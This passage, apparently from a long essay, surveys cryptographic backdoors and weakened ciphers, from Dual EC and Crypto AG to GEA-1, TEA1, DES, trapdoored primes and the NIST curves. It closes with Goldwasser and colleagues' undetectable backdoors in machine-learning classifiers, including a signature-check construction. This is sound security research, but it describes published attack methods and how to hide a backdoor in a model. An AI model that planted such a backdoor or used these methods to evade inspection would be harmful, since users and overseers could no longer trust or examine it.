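Intelligence agencies use the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a weakness that only its owner should be able to exploit. Dual EC looks like a good example. Critics of such schemes had mostly worried that somebody would steal the secret key, d. The intruder at Juniper instead replaced the public value, Q, with one whose secret he presumably knew. The mathematics that kept the original d secret could not prevent this change, which took only 32 bytes. Juniper then distributed his version as an official update.

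An intruder who can rewrite a company's source code can add any backdoor, and somebody did add a master password to Juniper's. That password went unnoticed for more than two years, so the new Q was not obviously better hidden in practice. But anyone who found the password could use it, while finding the new Q did not let researchers decrypt a single connection. To build something that selective from scratch, the intruder would have had to add a suitable generator and expose its output, and each extra change would have increased the risk of discovery. Juniper's code already contained such a generator and exposed its output, so attackers could, as Green put it, "simply walk in and change the drapes" by replacing Q.

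Nobody has shown that anyone held the original key, so it is uncertain whether anyone lost exclusive access in 2012. If no one held it, the intruder was the first to turn Juniper's trapdoor into a working backdoor. If someone did, the re-keying would have locked them out of every updated firewall and let the intruder in. Customers were exposed either way, and they included many US government agencies, according to the lawmakers' letter quoted in FCW's *Lawmakers press NSA for answers about Juniper hack from 2015* (2021).

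Three former senior intelligence officials told Reuters that the NSA has since changed its rules. Before it seeks a backdoor, it must now weigh the possible fallout and arrange for some warning if an adversary finds and manipulates it. A key holder could get such a warning by regularly checking that the key still works. But by then customers would already have the altered product, and the agency could not tell them what was wrong without revealing that it had a key.

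## Secretly weakened products: Crypto AG machines, GPRS phones and TETRA radios

Unlike the re-keyed Dual EC in Juniper's firewalls, the weaknesses in Crypto AG's cipher machines, in the GEA-1 cipher for early mobile data and in the TEA1 cipher for two-way radios were not protected by a secret key. Anyone who learned the designs could exploit them, so the makers relied on keeping the designs hidden from customers.

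### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, Argentina, India and Pakistan. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company for about $5.75 million and hid their ownership behind companies in Liechtenstein. American and German codebreakers could then decide how strong each machine would be. The BND sold its share to the CIA in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

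A government that bought a machine could check that it decrypted its own messages and that the encrypted text looked random. The rigged machines passed both checks. According to an internal CIA history, the agencies wanted weaknesses that the usual statistical tests would not detect and that would look like mistakes if anyone found them. Such tests detect simple patterns, such as one letter appearing too often. The rigged machines passed them even though their output was not computationally indistinguishable from random numbers, since codebreakers who knew the design could read it. Crypto AG also sold sound machines to friendly governments, and an expert who examined one of those would have found nothing wrong.

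Some customers became suspicious. After losing the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina suspected that its machines were compromised. Crypto AG sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician secretly working with the agencies. He said that the Americans had probably broken an old speech scrambler but that the main machines were unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying them. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. Bühler had known nothing about the rigging, but after his release he and some former colleagues told reporters what they suspected. *The Baltimore Sun* published a detailed account in 1995. The company denied everything, and a Swiss police investigation found no proof. Several countries suspended their contracts, but Iran soon resumed buying.

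The proof came in February 2020, when *The Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported on the CIA history, completed in 2004, and on a BND oral history. Both agencies declined to comment, but American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were authentic. The Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services investigated. It reported in November 2020 that Swiss foreign intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services owned Crypto AG and that the company was exporting weak machines. The ownership and the rigging are no longer in serious doubt, but claims about particular machines are harder to check because most of the two histories remains unpublished.

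### GEA-1: two registers that share too much

GPRS gave many people their first mobile internet connection in the early 2000s. A committee of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) designed the first GPRS cipher, GEA-1, in 1998 and kept the design secret. GEA-1 protects data on the radio link between a phone and a base station with a 64-bit key, so an eavesdropper should have to try up to 2⁶⁴ keys. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez et al., 2021) showed that about 2⁴⁰ steps are enough.

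GEA-1 first mixes the key with some public values to produce a secret 64-bit string, s. It uses s to fill three registers, A, B and C, which hold 31, 32 and 33 bits. The registers then run separately. At each step the cipher computes one bit from each register and combines the three with XOR to produce one bit of keystream. The phone encrypts a message by XORing it with the keystream.

Each register can start in every possible state, so an examiner who checks them one at a time finds nothing wrong. But A and C, which together hold 64 bits, have only 2⁴⁰ possible joint starting states instead of close to 2⁶⁴.

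A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose that s has four bits, and that two registers start as

A = (s₁ ⊕ s₂, s₃)

C = (s₁ ⊕ s₂ ⊕ s₃, s₄).

Each register can take all four possible values. But flipping both s₁ and s₂ changes neither register, so the pair has only 8 joint states instead of 16. In GEA-1, 24 independent combinations of flips leave both A and C unchanged, which cuts their joint states from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁴⁰.

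Beierle and colleagues regroup the information in s into 24 bits that affect only B, 32 bits that affect only A and C, and 8 bits that affect all three. B therefore depends on 32 bits, and A and C together depend on 40. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker computes B's output for all 2³² of its starting states and stores the results in a sorted table of 44.5 GiB.
2. She obtains 65 bits of keystream by guessing predictable parts of a message, such as its headers.
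3. For each of the 2⁴⁰ joint states of A and C, she combines their output with the known keystream. The result is what B must have produced, and she looks it up in the table.
4. A match gives her s, and she runs the mixing step backwards to get the key.

Building the table took 30 minutes on a cluster with four 64-core processors, and finding s took 25 minutes. An attacker can reuse the table for every later key. At the same speed, searching through 2⁶⁴ possibilities would take about 800 years.

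### Could it have been an accident?

Beierle and colleagues tested this by replacing the feedback rules of registers A and C a million times with random ones of the same type. The number of independent changes that left both registers unchanged never exceeded 9, compared with 24 in GEA-1. Of the random designs, 1,490 had 5 such changes, 366 had 6, 86 had 7, 26 had 8 and 5 had 9, so each count was about a quarter as common as the one before. If that pattern continued, roughly one design in a hundred trillion would have 24. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but the researchers concluded without it that the designers had very probably weakened the cipher on purpose. *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, by Amzaleg and Dinur, also describes the weakness as presumably intentional.

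ETSI's 1998 report suggests a motive for weakening GEA-1. It required the algorithm to be "generally exportable taking into account current export restrictions" and as strong as those restrictions allowed. After the 2021 paper appeared, an ETSI spokesperson told the news site Motherboard that export rules had limited GEA-1's strength.

Nobody has identified the rule that led to exactly 40 bits. A 1998 French decree comes close. It relaxed controls on the use and import of encryption that an attacker could break in 2⁴⁰ trials, but not on its export. It separately exempted civilian mobile phones without end-to-end encryption, whatever the strength of their cipher, though it still required permission to export base stations. French law alone therefore does not explain the design. Export rules also don't explain why the designers hid the weakness, since they could have accepted the usual 64-bit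 key and disclosed that the cipher ignored 24 bits of it.

The successor, GEA-2, came about a year later, after governments had eased export controls, and it does not have this flaw. Beierle and colleagues still found a way to break it in about 2⁴⁵ steps, but an attacker needs 1,600 bytes of known keystream, and they estimated that a full attack would take four months on their cluster. GEA-2 looks like an ordinary cipher that is too weak by modern standards.

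ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but all six models that the researchers tested, released between 2016 and 2018, still supported it. An attacker could record a conversation protected by the stronger GEA-3, then set up a fake base station that replayed the old authentication request and told the phone to use GEA-1. The phone would reuse the earlier key, and the attacker could recover it and decrypt the recording. In 2021, the industry added a test for GEA-1 to its certification of new phones. According to Ruhr University Bochum (2021), ETSI also decided that future smartphones should not support GEA-2.

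### TEA1: an 80-bit key in a 32-bit register

TETRA is a European radio standard that police forces, armies, railways and power companies use in more than 100 countries. ETSI published most of the standard in the 1990s but kept its ciphers secret. Manufacturers could see them only after signing a confidentiality agreement, and had to protect their radios against reverse engineering. Among these ciphers, TEA2 is for European emergency services and TEA3 is for emergency services elsewhere. TEA1 is for general use, including pipelines, electricity grids and some police forces outside Europe.

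All three take an 80-bit key. TEA1, however, feeds the ten bytes of the key into a register that holds only four. The keystream then depends only on those 32 bits and on public values. Each register state corresponds to 2⁴⁸ different keys, and an eavesdropper does not need to know which one the radio has.

In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) tried all 2³² states in about 52 seconds on one ordinary graphics card. At that speed, a search through 80-bit keys would take more than 400 million years. To recognise the right state, they looked for messages that the network had sent several times. The encrypted copies differ, but the right state decrypts them all to the same text. An eavesdropper can also get the full key, which works across the whole network, by recovering the 32-bit value on three different channels and combining them. This takes another seven minutes.

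Meijer and colleagues extracted the cipher from a Motorola radio whose processor kept the algorithms encrypted in a protected area. They used a programming error to run their own code on the radio, then worked out the keys that protected the algorithms by measuring tiny differences in how long the processor took to decrypt data. Once they could read TEA1, the weakness was obvious. They told the Dutch cybersecurity authorities in December 2021 and published in the summer of 2023, after manufacturers had time to prepare fixes for some of their other findings.

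### Is an export restriction a backdoor?

ETSI (2023) responded that export controls determine how strong encryption can be, and that it "does not consider that this constitutes a 'backdoor'". Schneier (2023) replied in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios* that weakening a cipher to meet export controls is "the very definition of a backdoor".

Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI body responsible for TETRA, gave a fuller defence to the journalist Kim Zetter in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He said TEA1 could not have been exported with 80 bits of real strength, and that ETSI would have preferred a stronger key. A committee that included government members had designed TEA1, and the TETRA group learned of the key reduction only when the committee delivered the cipher. An ETSI spokeswoman added that the radio manufacturers knew about the reduction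 and could have advised their customers. Murgatroyd agreed that the public did not know.

The export explanation is believable. Murgatroyd said that some companies had to supply TEA1 because governments had refused to let them export TEA3. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) also mentions a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006 that described the encryption in Italian TETRA radios for Iran as "less than 40-bits". Export limits explain why the cipher was weak, but not why buyers were told that it had an 80-bit key. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, by Alich, Askeland and colleagues, points out that an openly 32-bit key would have met the same rules. The paper calls the word "backdoor" debatable, partly because the weakness is plain to anyone who sees the algorithm. If a backdoor is a deliberate, hidden way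 to defeat a system, TEA1 had one, whatever its designers' reason.

Murgatroyd also thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, which is doubtful. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, used about 250 university computers to find a 40-bit key for another cipher in three and a half hours. Searching all 32-bit keys takes 1/256 of the work, or less than a minute on the same machines.

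ETSI published its ciphers in 2024, including three new ones. TEA7, which replaces TEA1, takes a 192-bit key but has an effective strength of 56 bits. A talk summary hosted by C3VOC, a volunteer group that records hacker conferences, describes TEA7 as the only new cipher available to critical infrastructure. Alich and colleagues cite ETSI's own documents for the 56-bit figure, so buyers can at least look it up.

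### The unsettled case of TEA3

Meijer and colleagues also found that TEA3's substitution table, which replaces each byte with another, gives the same result for two different inputs and never produces one of the 256 possible values. Cipher designers normally avoid this. One cryptographer told Zetter that it "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and expected somebody to publish an attack within a year or so.

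The duplicated value and the missing one differ by a single bit, so the duplication could be a copying error. Alich and colleagues also found that TEA3's 80-bit key register splits into two 40-bit parts. This would let an attacker recover about three quarters of all keys faster than by ordinary search if the public value that changes with each message had at least 32 bits, but it has only 29. They found no practical attack, and the duplicated value does not seem to help one. The published evidence does not show whether TEA3 contains a trap that nobody has found or is just poorly designed.

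### End-to-end encryption and the findings of 2025

In 2023 ETSI and TCCA, a TETRA industry association, recommended end-to-end encryption to users worried about TEA1. This adds a second layer of encryption that only the sender and receiver can remove. The design of the end-to-end encryption was also secret, so Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels reverse-engineered a popular version made by the radio company Sepura.

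One of its options used AES, a strong public cipher, with a 128-bit key that the software cut to 56 bits. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) lists this among several new flaws. Searching 56 bits takes about 17 million times as much work as searching 32. At the speed of the TEA1 search, one graphics card would need about 28 years, and a thousand cards about ten days. heise online's *Digital public authority radio* reports that export control was apparently the reason again, and that customers had not been clearly told. The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) reports ETSI's reply that the scheme is not part of its standard and came from a TCCA group. That is a fair point about responsibility, but ETSI and TCCA had jointly recommended end-to-end encryption, and some users may have replaced one secretly shortened key with another. The finding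 does not affect users of the full-strength options in the same way.

The researchers also found that networks supporting several ciphers use the same network key for all of them. An eavesdropper who recovers that key from TEA1 traffic can use it to decrypt TEA2 or TEA3 traffic. As with GEA-1, leaving the weak cipher enabled can expose traffic protected by a stronger one.

### How the secrets ended, and who could use them

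| Product | Weakness dates from | Public proof | What provided the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG machines | 1970 or earlier | 2020 | Leaked intelligence histories, then a parliamentary inquiry |
| GEA-1 | 1998 | 2021 | An anonymous source gave researchers the algorithm |
| TEA1 | Mid-1990s | 2023 | Researchers extracted the algorithm from a radio |

The Crypto AG secret lasted about 50 years, the GPRS secret 23 and the TETRA secret more than 25, but none was complete for that long. Bühler's colleagues at Crypto AG had talked in the 1990s. Karsten Nohl and Luca Melette reverse-engineered GEA-1 and demonstrated an attack in 2011 without publishing its details. The weaknesses in GEA-1 and TEA1 could be proved from the algorithms alone, but proving who owned Crypto AG required documents.

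The designers of GEA-1 and TEA1 reduced the number of possibilities that an attacker must try. Neither cipher has an equivalent of Dual EC's d, so the reduction is the same for everybody. The only remaining barrier is the time the search takes, which falls as computers improve.

People other than Crypto AG's owners also found out about the weaknesses in its machines. Around 1980, two of the company's own engineers, who did not know about the rigging, concluded that they could break one machine by comparing 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message. The Dutch computer scientist Bart Jacobs disclosed in 2020 that the BND had told Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands and France about rigged machines so that those countries could read the traffic too. The Swiss inquiry found that Switzerland's intelligence service had also obtained and used this knowledge.

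The owners had agreed to share with some of these readers, but anyone who found the weakness could exploit it without their consent. Before Meijer and colleagues published, a team at Ruhr University Bochum had received TEA1 from an anonymous source and found the same weakness, but did not intend to publish. At least two groups outside the industry could therefore have decrypted TEA1 traffic while its users still believed they had 80-bit keys. ETSI said in 2023 that it knew of no attacks on working networks, but passive eavesdropping on radio leaves no trace.

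## Unexplained constants: DES, trapdoored primes, the NIST curves and a Russian cipher

People were suspicious of unexplained tables in ciphers long before anyone outside the industry saw the one in TEA3. When the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, it published the cipher's tables but not the reasons for them, and critics suspected a trapdoor. The critics were wrong about the tables, but the answer is less clear for later suspicions about large primes, the elliptic curves that protect much of the web, and a table in two Russian standards.

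### The S-boxes of DES

A team at IBM designed DES around 1974, with technical advice from the NSA. DES encrypts 64 bits at a time under a 56-bit key, in 16 rounds. Each round XORs part of the message with part of the key and looks up the result in eight tables called S-boxes, each of which maps six bits to four.

Coppersmith (1994) explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of DES. Without them, every bit of the output would be an XOR of message bits and key bits, and anyone with a few messages and their encryptions could find the key by solving simple equations. If the S-boxes were secretly close to linear, someone who knew the pattern could exploit it, so critics wanted to know how IBM had chosen them. IBM didn't say, and the NSA's part in the design made critics more suspicious. In 1976 Martin Hellman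 and six colleagues worked out several of the design rules by studying the S-boxes, but IBM did not confirm the rules or explain their purpose.

The explanation came from an attack that others rediscovered. Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their method was faster than exhaustive key search for versions with up to 15 rounds.

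Differential cryptanalysis follows two messages, chosen so that they differ in a known way, through the cipher. Suppose that the inputs to an S-box are a ⊕ k and b ⊕ k, where k is the unknown part of the key. Then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b,

so the attacker knows the difference between the inputs without knowing k. She cannot be sure of the difference between the outputs, but some differences are likelier than others. In the first S-box, for example, 32 pairs of inputs differ by 110100. Eight of these pairs give outputs that differ by 0010, whereas an even spread over the 16 possible differences would give only two. The attacker strings likely differences together from round to round. When a pair of encrypted messages ends with the difference she predicted, she can deduce some bits of the key.

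Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes, wrote that IBM's team knew this attack by 1974 and called it the "T attack". One of the team's rules was that no more than eight of the 32 pairs with a given input difference may produce the same output difference. Other rules forced any difference to spread to many S-boxes. The attacker's best remaining option was a pattern that affects three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round, and the team arranged the S-boxes to make that unlikely too. The pattern survives each of those rounds with a probability of 35/8192, or about 1 in 234. It has to survive six of them, so about one pair in 234⁶, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴, behaves as the attacker wants. This agrees with Biham and Shamir's later estimate of how many messages their attack on the full cipher needs. The attacker would have to choose more than 10¹⁵ bytes of text and get someone with the key to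 encrypt it all.

IBM kept quiet because the attack works on many ciphers. After talks with the NSA, it decided that explaining the S-boxes would reveal the technique and deprive the United States of an advantage over other countries. Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, report that Coppersmith disclosed the team's early knowledge of the attack shortly before their book went to the publishers. For more than a decade, outsiders could not tell this innocent secrecy from an attempt to hide a backdoor.

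Coppersmith acknowledges that he was defending his own work, but readers could check his account by testing the published tables against his rules and against differential cryptanalysis. Randomly chosen S-boxes would have resisted that attack much less well. Mitsuru Matsui soon found another attack that the designers had not foreseen, linear cryptanalysis, which needs less text and does not require the attacker to choose it. Coppersmith wrote that a stronger rule against near-linear patterns would have helped, but that as far as he could recall the team did not have one. Linear cryptanalysis was still not a practical threat to DES, and nobody has found a trapdoor in the S-boxes since.

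### The complaint about the key

Critics had also complained, correctly, that a 56-bit key was too short. According to the NSA's internal history, later declassified, the agency helped to strengthen the S-boxes but tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two compromised on 56.

In June 1997 a volunteer project called DESCHALL won a public contest by finding a DES key in 96 days, using spare time on thousands of computers. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found one in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. In January 1999 the same machine and a network of volunteers' computers together took 22 hours and 15 minutes.

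DES's short key was a real weakness, and the NSA had wanted an even shorter one. But the published standard stated the key length, so buyers could judge it for themselves, unlike buyers of TETRA radios that used TEA1.

### Primes with a hidden form

Diffie-Hellman key exchange and the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA) depend on a large prime p. They are secure only if nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem for that prime, which means finding a secret exponent a from gᵃ mod p. Many users can safely share an ordinary prime, and NIST encouraged this in its draft of the DSA in the early 1990s. Some cryptographers worried that whoever supplied the prime could have chosen one that was easier to attack.

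In 1992 Daniel Gordon showed how to construct a prime p with a hidden trapdoor. The number field sieve, the fastest known method for computing discrete logarithms modulo a large prime, works with two polynomials linked to p. It uses them to calculate pairs of whole numbers and keeps a pair only when both numbers have only small prime factors. Smaller numbers are more likely to pass this test, so the method runs much faster if the polynomials have unusually small coefficients. For most primes no such polynomials exist. Gordon proposed choosing the polynomials first and calculating the prime from them.

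For a small example, take the polynomial 2x² + 3x + 3 and the fraction 10/7. Putting the fraction into the polynomial and multiplying by 7² gives

p = 2 × 10² + 3 × 10 × 7 + 3 × 7² = 557,

which is prime. The designer publishes 557 and keeps the polynomial and the fraction secret. An examiner who guesses the polynomial can confirm the trick. She finds that x = 81 makes it a multiple of 557, and that 81 behaves like 10/7, because 7 × 81 = 567 leaves remainder 10. With a wrong guess she finds nothing useful.

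At realistic sizes there are too many polynomials to guess. Fried, Gaudry and colleagues (2016), in *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*, built a 1,024-bit prime from a polynomial of degree six with coefficients of up to 11 bits. An ordinary attack on the DSA takes about 2⁸⁰ steps. More than 2⁸⁰ polynomials fit that description, and testing each one takes more work than one step of the attack, so an examiner would do more work to find the trapdoor than to break the system without it. Both numbers in the fraction must also be large, because a small one would leave traces in the first or last digits of p.

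Creating the prime took 12 hours on one processor core. Fried and colleagues then used the hidden polynomials to attack it. The first stage took about a month on some 3,000 cores, and the second took another month. The whole computation would have taken one core about 400 years. After that, they could find any individual secret exponent in 80 minutes. They demonstrated this by calculating the discrete logarithm of a number made from the first 308 digits of π.

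Earlier in 2016, another team had spent about 5,000 core-years on a 768-bit prime with no trapdoor. The comparison slightly overstates how much the trapdoor helped, because Fried and colleagues chose a type of prime that made part of the work easier. But an ordinary 1,024-bit prime would have been far harder to attack than the 768-bit one. By the estimates they cite, it would have needed special hardware costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

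### A trapdoor whose existence is deniable

People argued about who knew the secret number d in Dual EC, but with a suspicious prime they cannot even establish that there is a secret. An honest prime almost certainly has no such hidden polynomials. By a rough count, fewer than one 1,024-bit prime in 2⁵⁰⁰ has a pair as small as the one in the experiment. The trapdoor is therefore either there or not, but an examiner has no feasible way to tell which. Fried and colleagues looked for a better test and failed to find one, though nobody has proved that one is impossible. If the polynomials leaked, anyone could calculate p from them instantly, and the designer would have no believable excuse.

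At a Eurocrypt panel in 1992, most speakers thought it would be difficult to hide a useful trapdoor in a prime. They were discussing 512-bit primes and the number field sieve of the time, which left a designer so few suitable polynomials that an examiner could try them all. Larger primes and better mathematics removed that obstacle, but influential textbooks kept repeating the old conclusion.

As late as 2015, Koblitz and Menezes wrote in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that in two decades nobody had found a way to put a backdoor in the DSA. That may be true of the algorithm itself, since its users can generate their own primes, but the experiment showed a year later that a DSA system can be backdoored if it uses a prime from somebody else.

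NIST's standard describes how to derive a prime from a published seed so that others can check it, but publishing the seed is optional and few suppliers do it. In September 2016, more than 900,000 web servers used primes from RFC 5114, a widely used list that gives no seeds. Fried and colleagues searched more than two million primes in use for badly hidden polynomials and found only a few primes whose special form was obvious, such as 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1,093,337. A competent designer would have hidden the polynomial well enough to escape this search, so the search provides little evidence about well-hidden trapdoors.

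Longer primes make a trapdoor harder to exploit. Fried and colleagues estimate that exploiting one in a 2,048-bit prime would take about 6.4 billion core-years. That is probably more computation than anyone can manage, although it is still much less than a 2,048-bit prime without a trapdoor should require.

### The seeds of the NIST curves

Elliptic curves raise a similar problem. In 1997 the public learned of a fast attack on a rare class of curves, and the American banking committee standardising elliptic-curve cryptography worried that other classes might also be vulnerable. It decided to include some randomly generated curves, which were unlikely to belong to any special class. The NSA offered to supply them, and NIST adopted them in 2000. One of them, P-256, is now among the most widely used curves.

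Each curve comes with a seed, a random-looking 160-bit string. Anyone can run the seed through the hash function SHA-1 and check that the result gives the curve's coefficients. Since nobody can feasibly run SHA-1 backwards, the NSA could not have picked a weak curve first and then found a seed to match. The standards therefore described the curves as "verifiably" random.

The check does not prove that. In 1999 Michael Scott pointed out that if one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency could have tried a million seeds until one produced such a curve. He asked why it had not used the digits of π. The origin of the seeds is as unexplained as that of Dual EC's Q, but to exploit the NIST curves the NSA would have needed an attack that nobody else knows, not just a secret number.

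### What a rigged curve would have required

Koblitz and Menezes argue that the unknown attack would also have had to work on an enormous number of curves. There are about 2²⁵⁷ essentially different curves over the field that P-256 uses, and about one in 2⁸ has a prime number of points, as the standard requires. If the NSA could break one in 2⁴⁰ of those, it would have had to try about 2⁴⁸ seeds to find one, and there would be about 2²⁰⁹ weak curves in all. Koblitz and Menezes think it very unlikely that academic researchers would have missed such a large family for so long.

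Bernstein and Lange (2024), in *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography*, reply that the size of a family does not determine how easily people find it. Some known weak families are tiny and others are common, and researchers find them by studying possible attacks, "not by Geiger counters". They also describe a way to rig a curve with a much smaller family. Two curves with the same number of points are connected by maps called isogenies, which can turn a hard problem on one curve into the same problem on the other. The NSA could have done the following:

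1. Generate about 2⁶⁹ curves from seeds, and as many from the weak family.
2. Keep those with a prime number of points, about 2⁶¹ on each side, and look for a weak curve and a seeded curve with the same number.
3. Find an isogeny between the two, and publish the seeded curve.

The published curve would not look weak, but the NSA could transfer any problem on it to the weak curve. Only the NSA would know which member of the weak family was connected to P-256, even if an outsider later discovered the family.

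When Bernstein and Lange sent them this argument in 2017, Koblitz and Menezes conceded they had overstated the technical difficulty. But they calculated that the search would take at least 2⁸⁶ operations on single bits, which they considered almost certainly beyond the NSA in 1997. Bernstein and Lange disagree, estimating that half a million Pentium II processors could have done it in a year for a few hundred million dollars, about a tenth of the agency's annual budget.

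Their estimate makes cost a weak defence. A stronger one is that nobody has found the kind of attack on which the theory depends. According to Koblitz and Menezes, researchers have discovered no new class of weak curves over prime fields since 1997. They also argue that the NSA would have been taking a great risk by approving P-256 and P-384 for classified American communications in 2005 if it knew they were weak. This argument is less convincing if only the NSA could use the weakness, as the Department of Defense's use of Dual EC suggests.

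### The lost joke

Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who supplied the curves, gave his explanation in emails that Bernstein and Lange later published. He wrote to Bernstein in September 2014 that his team had made the seeds by hashing "a humorous message", probably with SHA-1. The following June he recalled that the message was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", apparently followed by a counter so they could try again when a curve was unsuitable. He said his colleague Bob Reiter had written the code but no longer remembered the details, and that they could not find the files.

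If Solinas remembered correctly, the standards were wrong to call the seeds random. His account would also be an odd cover story, since it contradicts the official one. But it came 17 years after the event, and nobody has been able to confirm it. Bernstein and Lange tried by hashing many similar sentences, but gave up.

Steve Weis asked NIST for its records on the seeds in 2019 and later published what he could find out about them. His research inspired the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda to offer a reward in 2023, a few months after Solinas died. *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* promised $12,288 to whoever found the five original messages, or three times as much if the winner gave the money to charity. The first person to recover any one of them would get half. Valsorda calculated that the counter for P-256 was very probably below 1,175, so most of the work is guessing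 the sentence, its punctuation and the way the counter was written. A group from the Ethereum cryptocurrency community also raised money for the search, according to *Supercharging the NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds Bounty*. As of July 2026, Valsorda's page listed no winner.

Solinas thought that the message would prove the NSA's innocence. Bernstein and Lange disagree, because varying the names, wording and punctuation gives far more than a billion plausible sentences. An attacker looking for a one-in-a-billion weakness could therefore hash jokes as easily as random strings. They are right, but the message would still confirm Solinas's account and make the isogeny method less plausible. That method needs about 2⁶⁹ seeds, and a short joke with a small counter probably allows far fewer.

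Valsorda does not think the fears about the curves are well founded. The evidence favours his view, but mostly because researchers have found nothing to support those fears, and the seeds still have no verified explanation.

### The S-box of Streebog and Kuznyechik

Russia adopted the hash function Streebog as a standard in 2012 and the cipher Kuznyechik in 2015. Both use the same S-box, a table called π that replaces each of the 256 possible bytes with another. The designers published the table without explaining it.

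Biryukov, Perrin and Udovenko (2015), in *Reverse-Engineering the S-Box of Streebog, Kuznyechik and Stribob*, calculated that a random table has a probability of at most about 2⁻⁸²·⁷ of resisting differential cryptanalysis as well as π does. That alone makes it unbelievable that π was simply chosen at random, but it is not a reason for alarm. Careful designers want a table that resists this attack, as IBM's did, and π's designers might have improved a random table step by step. Biryukov and colleagues then found two quite different ways of building π from smaller parts, which suggested that it had a deeper structure.

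Léo Perrin found a simpler one in *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (2019). He shows that π belongs to a small family of tables, which he calls TKlogs, closely related to logarithms in a finite field. A finite field is a set of numbers, here the 256 bytes, with its own rules for addition and multiplication. Multiplication divides the 255 nonzero bytes into 17 groups of 15, and addition divides all 256 bytes into 16 groups of 16. The table π sends 16 of the 17 multiplication groups each into a different addition group. For any given choice of these groups, a random table would do this with a probability below 2⁻⁸⁰⁰.

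The designers' reported account does not fit the table's structure. Perrin wrote in *New Results on the Russian S-box*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, that they had never disclosed their method and had claimed to have generated the table randomly. If he has represented their claim correctly, it cannot be true in any ordinary sense. The structure is good evidence that somebody chose it on purpose.

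It is much weaker evidence of a backdoor. The S-boxes of DES also had a deliberate structure that their designers refused to explain, and that structure made the cipher stronger. Engineers can always build TKlogs efficiently in hardware, which is at least one innocent advantage. Perrin does not object to algebraic tables as such. On his web page *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, he sees nothing wrong with the related kind of table in the Belarusian cipher BelT, whose designers explained their choice.

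Perrin is more worried about how π interacts with the rest of Streebog. After the S-box, the hash function mixes the bytes with a fixed matrix. He found that this matrix can be written over the same finite field as π and that it interacts with the groups in a nontrivial way. A designer planting a weakness might want such a match, but it could also result from using the same field throughout the design. Perrin tried and failed to turn his results into an attack, and no attack that uses the structure is publicly known.

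For DES, outsiders rediscovered the attack that explained the tables, and a designer later published rules that outsiders could check. Nobody has found an attack that would explain π, whether the table was designed to resist it or to allow it. Perrin told the mailing list that he would not recommend the two algorithms until their designers had satisfactorily explained their choice. The table may be harmless, but his advice is reasonable for anyone free to use something else.

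## Model backdoors planted through signatures and training randomness

The designers of Streebog left a table of 256 numbers unexplained. Even the people who train a neural network cannot explain why each weight has its value, so an examiner has no design rules to check the weights against. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed two main ways to hide a backdoor in a model. The first adds a signature check, which anyone who can read the weights can find. The second tampers with the random numbers used in training, and no efficient examiner can detect it without solving a hard lattice problem.

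### What the definition requires

In their definition, the algorithm Backdoor produces the classifier h̃ and its key, and the algorithm Activate uses the key to find a nearby input for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. "Nearby" means within a fixed distance, such as a maximum number of changed entries. Undetectability is defined relative to a particular honest training algorithm, and the guarantee must hold whatever the data. The classifier h̃ must therefore be about as accurate as an honestly trained one, because otherwise an examiner could detect the difference by testing it.

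Undetectable backdoors would also undermine tests of robustness. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly. Ordinary networks have many of them, and attackers can find them without a key. Suppose a training method produced classifiers that had none. If a dishonest trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor in such a classifier, every input would have an adversarial example, but no efficient test could distinguish the backdoored classifier from a perfectly robust one. A buyer therefore could not establish robustness by examining the finished model.

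### A signature check inside the network

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a backdoor that works like a master password. The trainer divides each input's numerical entries into n groups and secretly chooses, for each group, whether an odd or an even number of entries should be non-negative. A small circuit in the network checks inputs against this pattern. If every group matches, the network gives the answer the attacker has encoded in one chosen entry, and otherwise it answers normally. An input matches a randomly chosen pattern by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but the attacker can make any input match by flipping at most one sign per group. However, anyone who reads the circuit learns the pattern and can use it, as with InterBase's password.

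A digital signature removes this weakness. The trainer makes a pair of keys, builds the public verification key into the network, and keeps the private signing key. The network treats each input as having three parts: the main content w, one bit y for the answer the attacker wants, and a stretch σ where a signature can go. If h is the original classifier, the altered one computes

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y),

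h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

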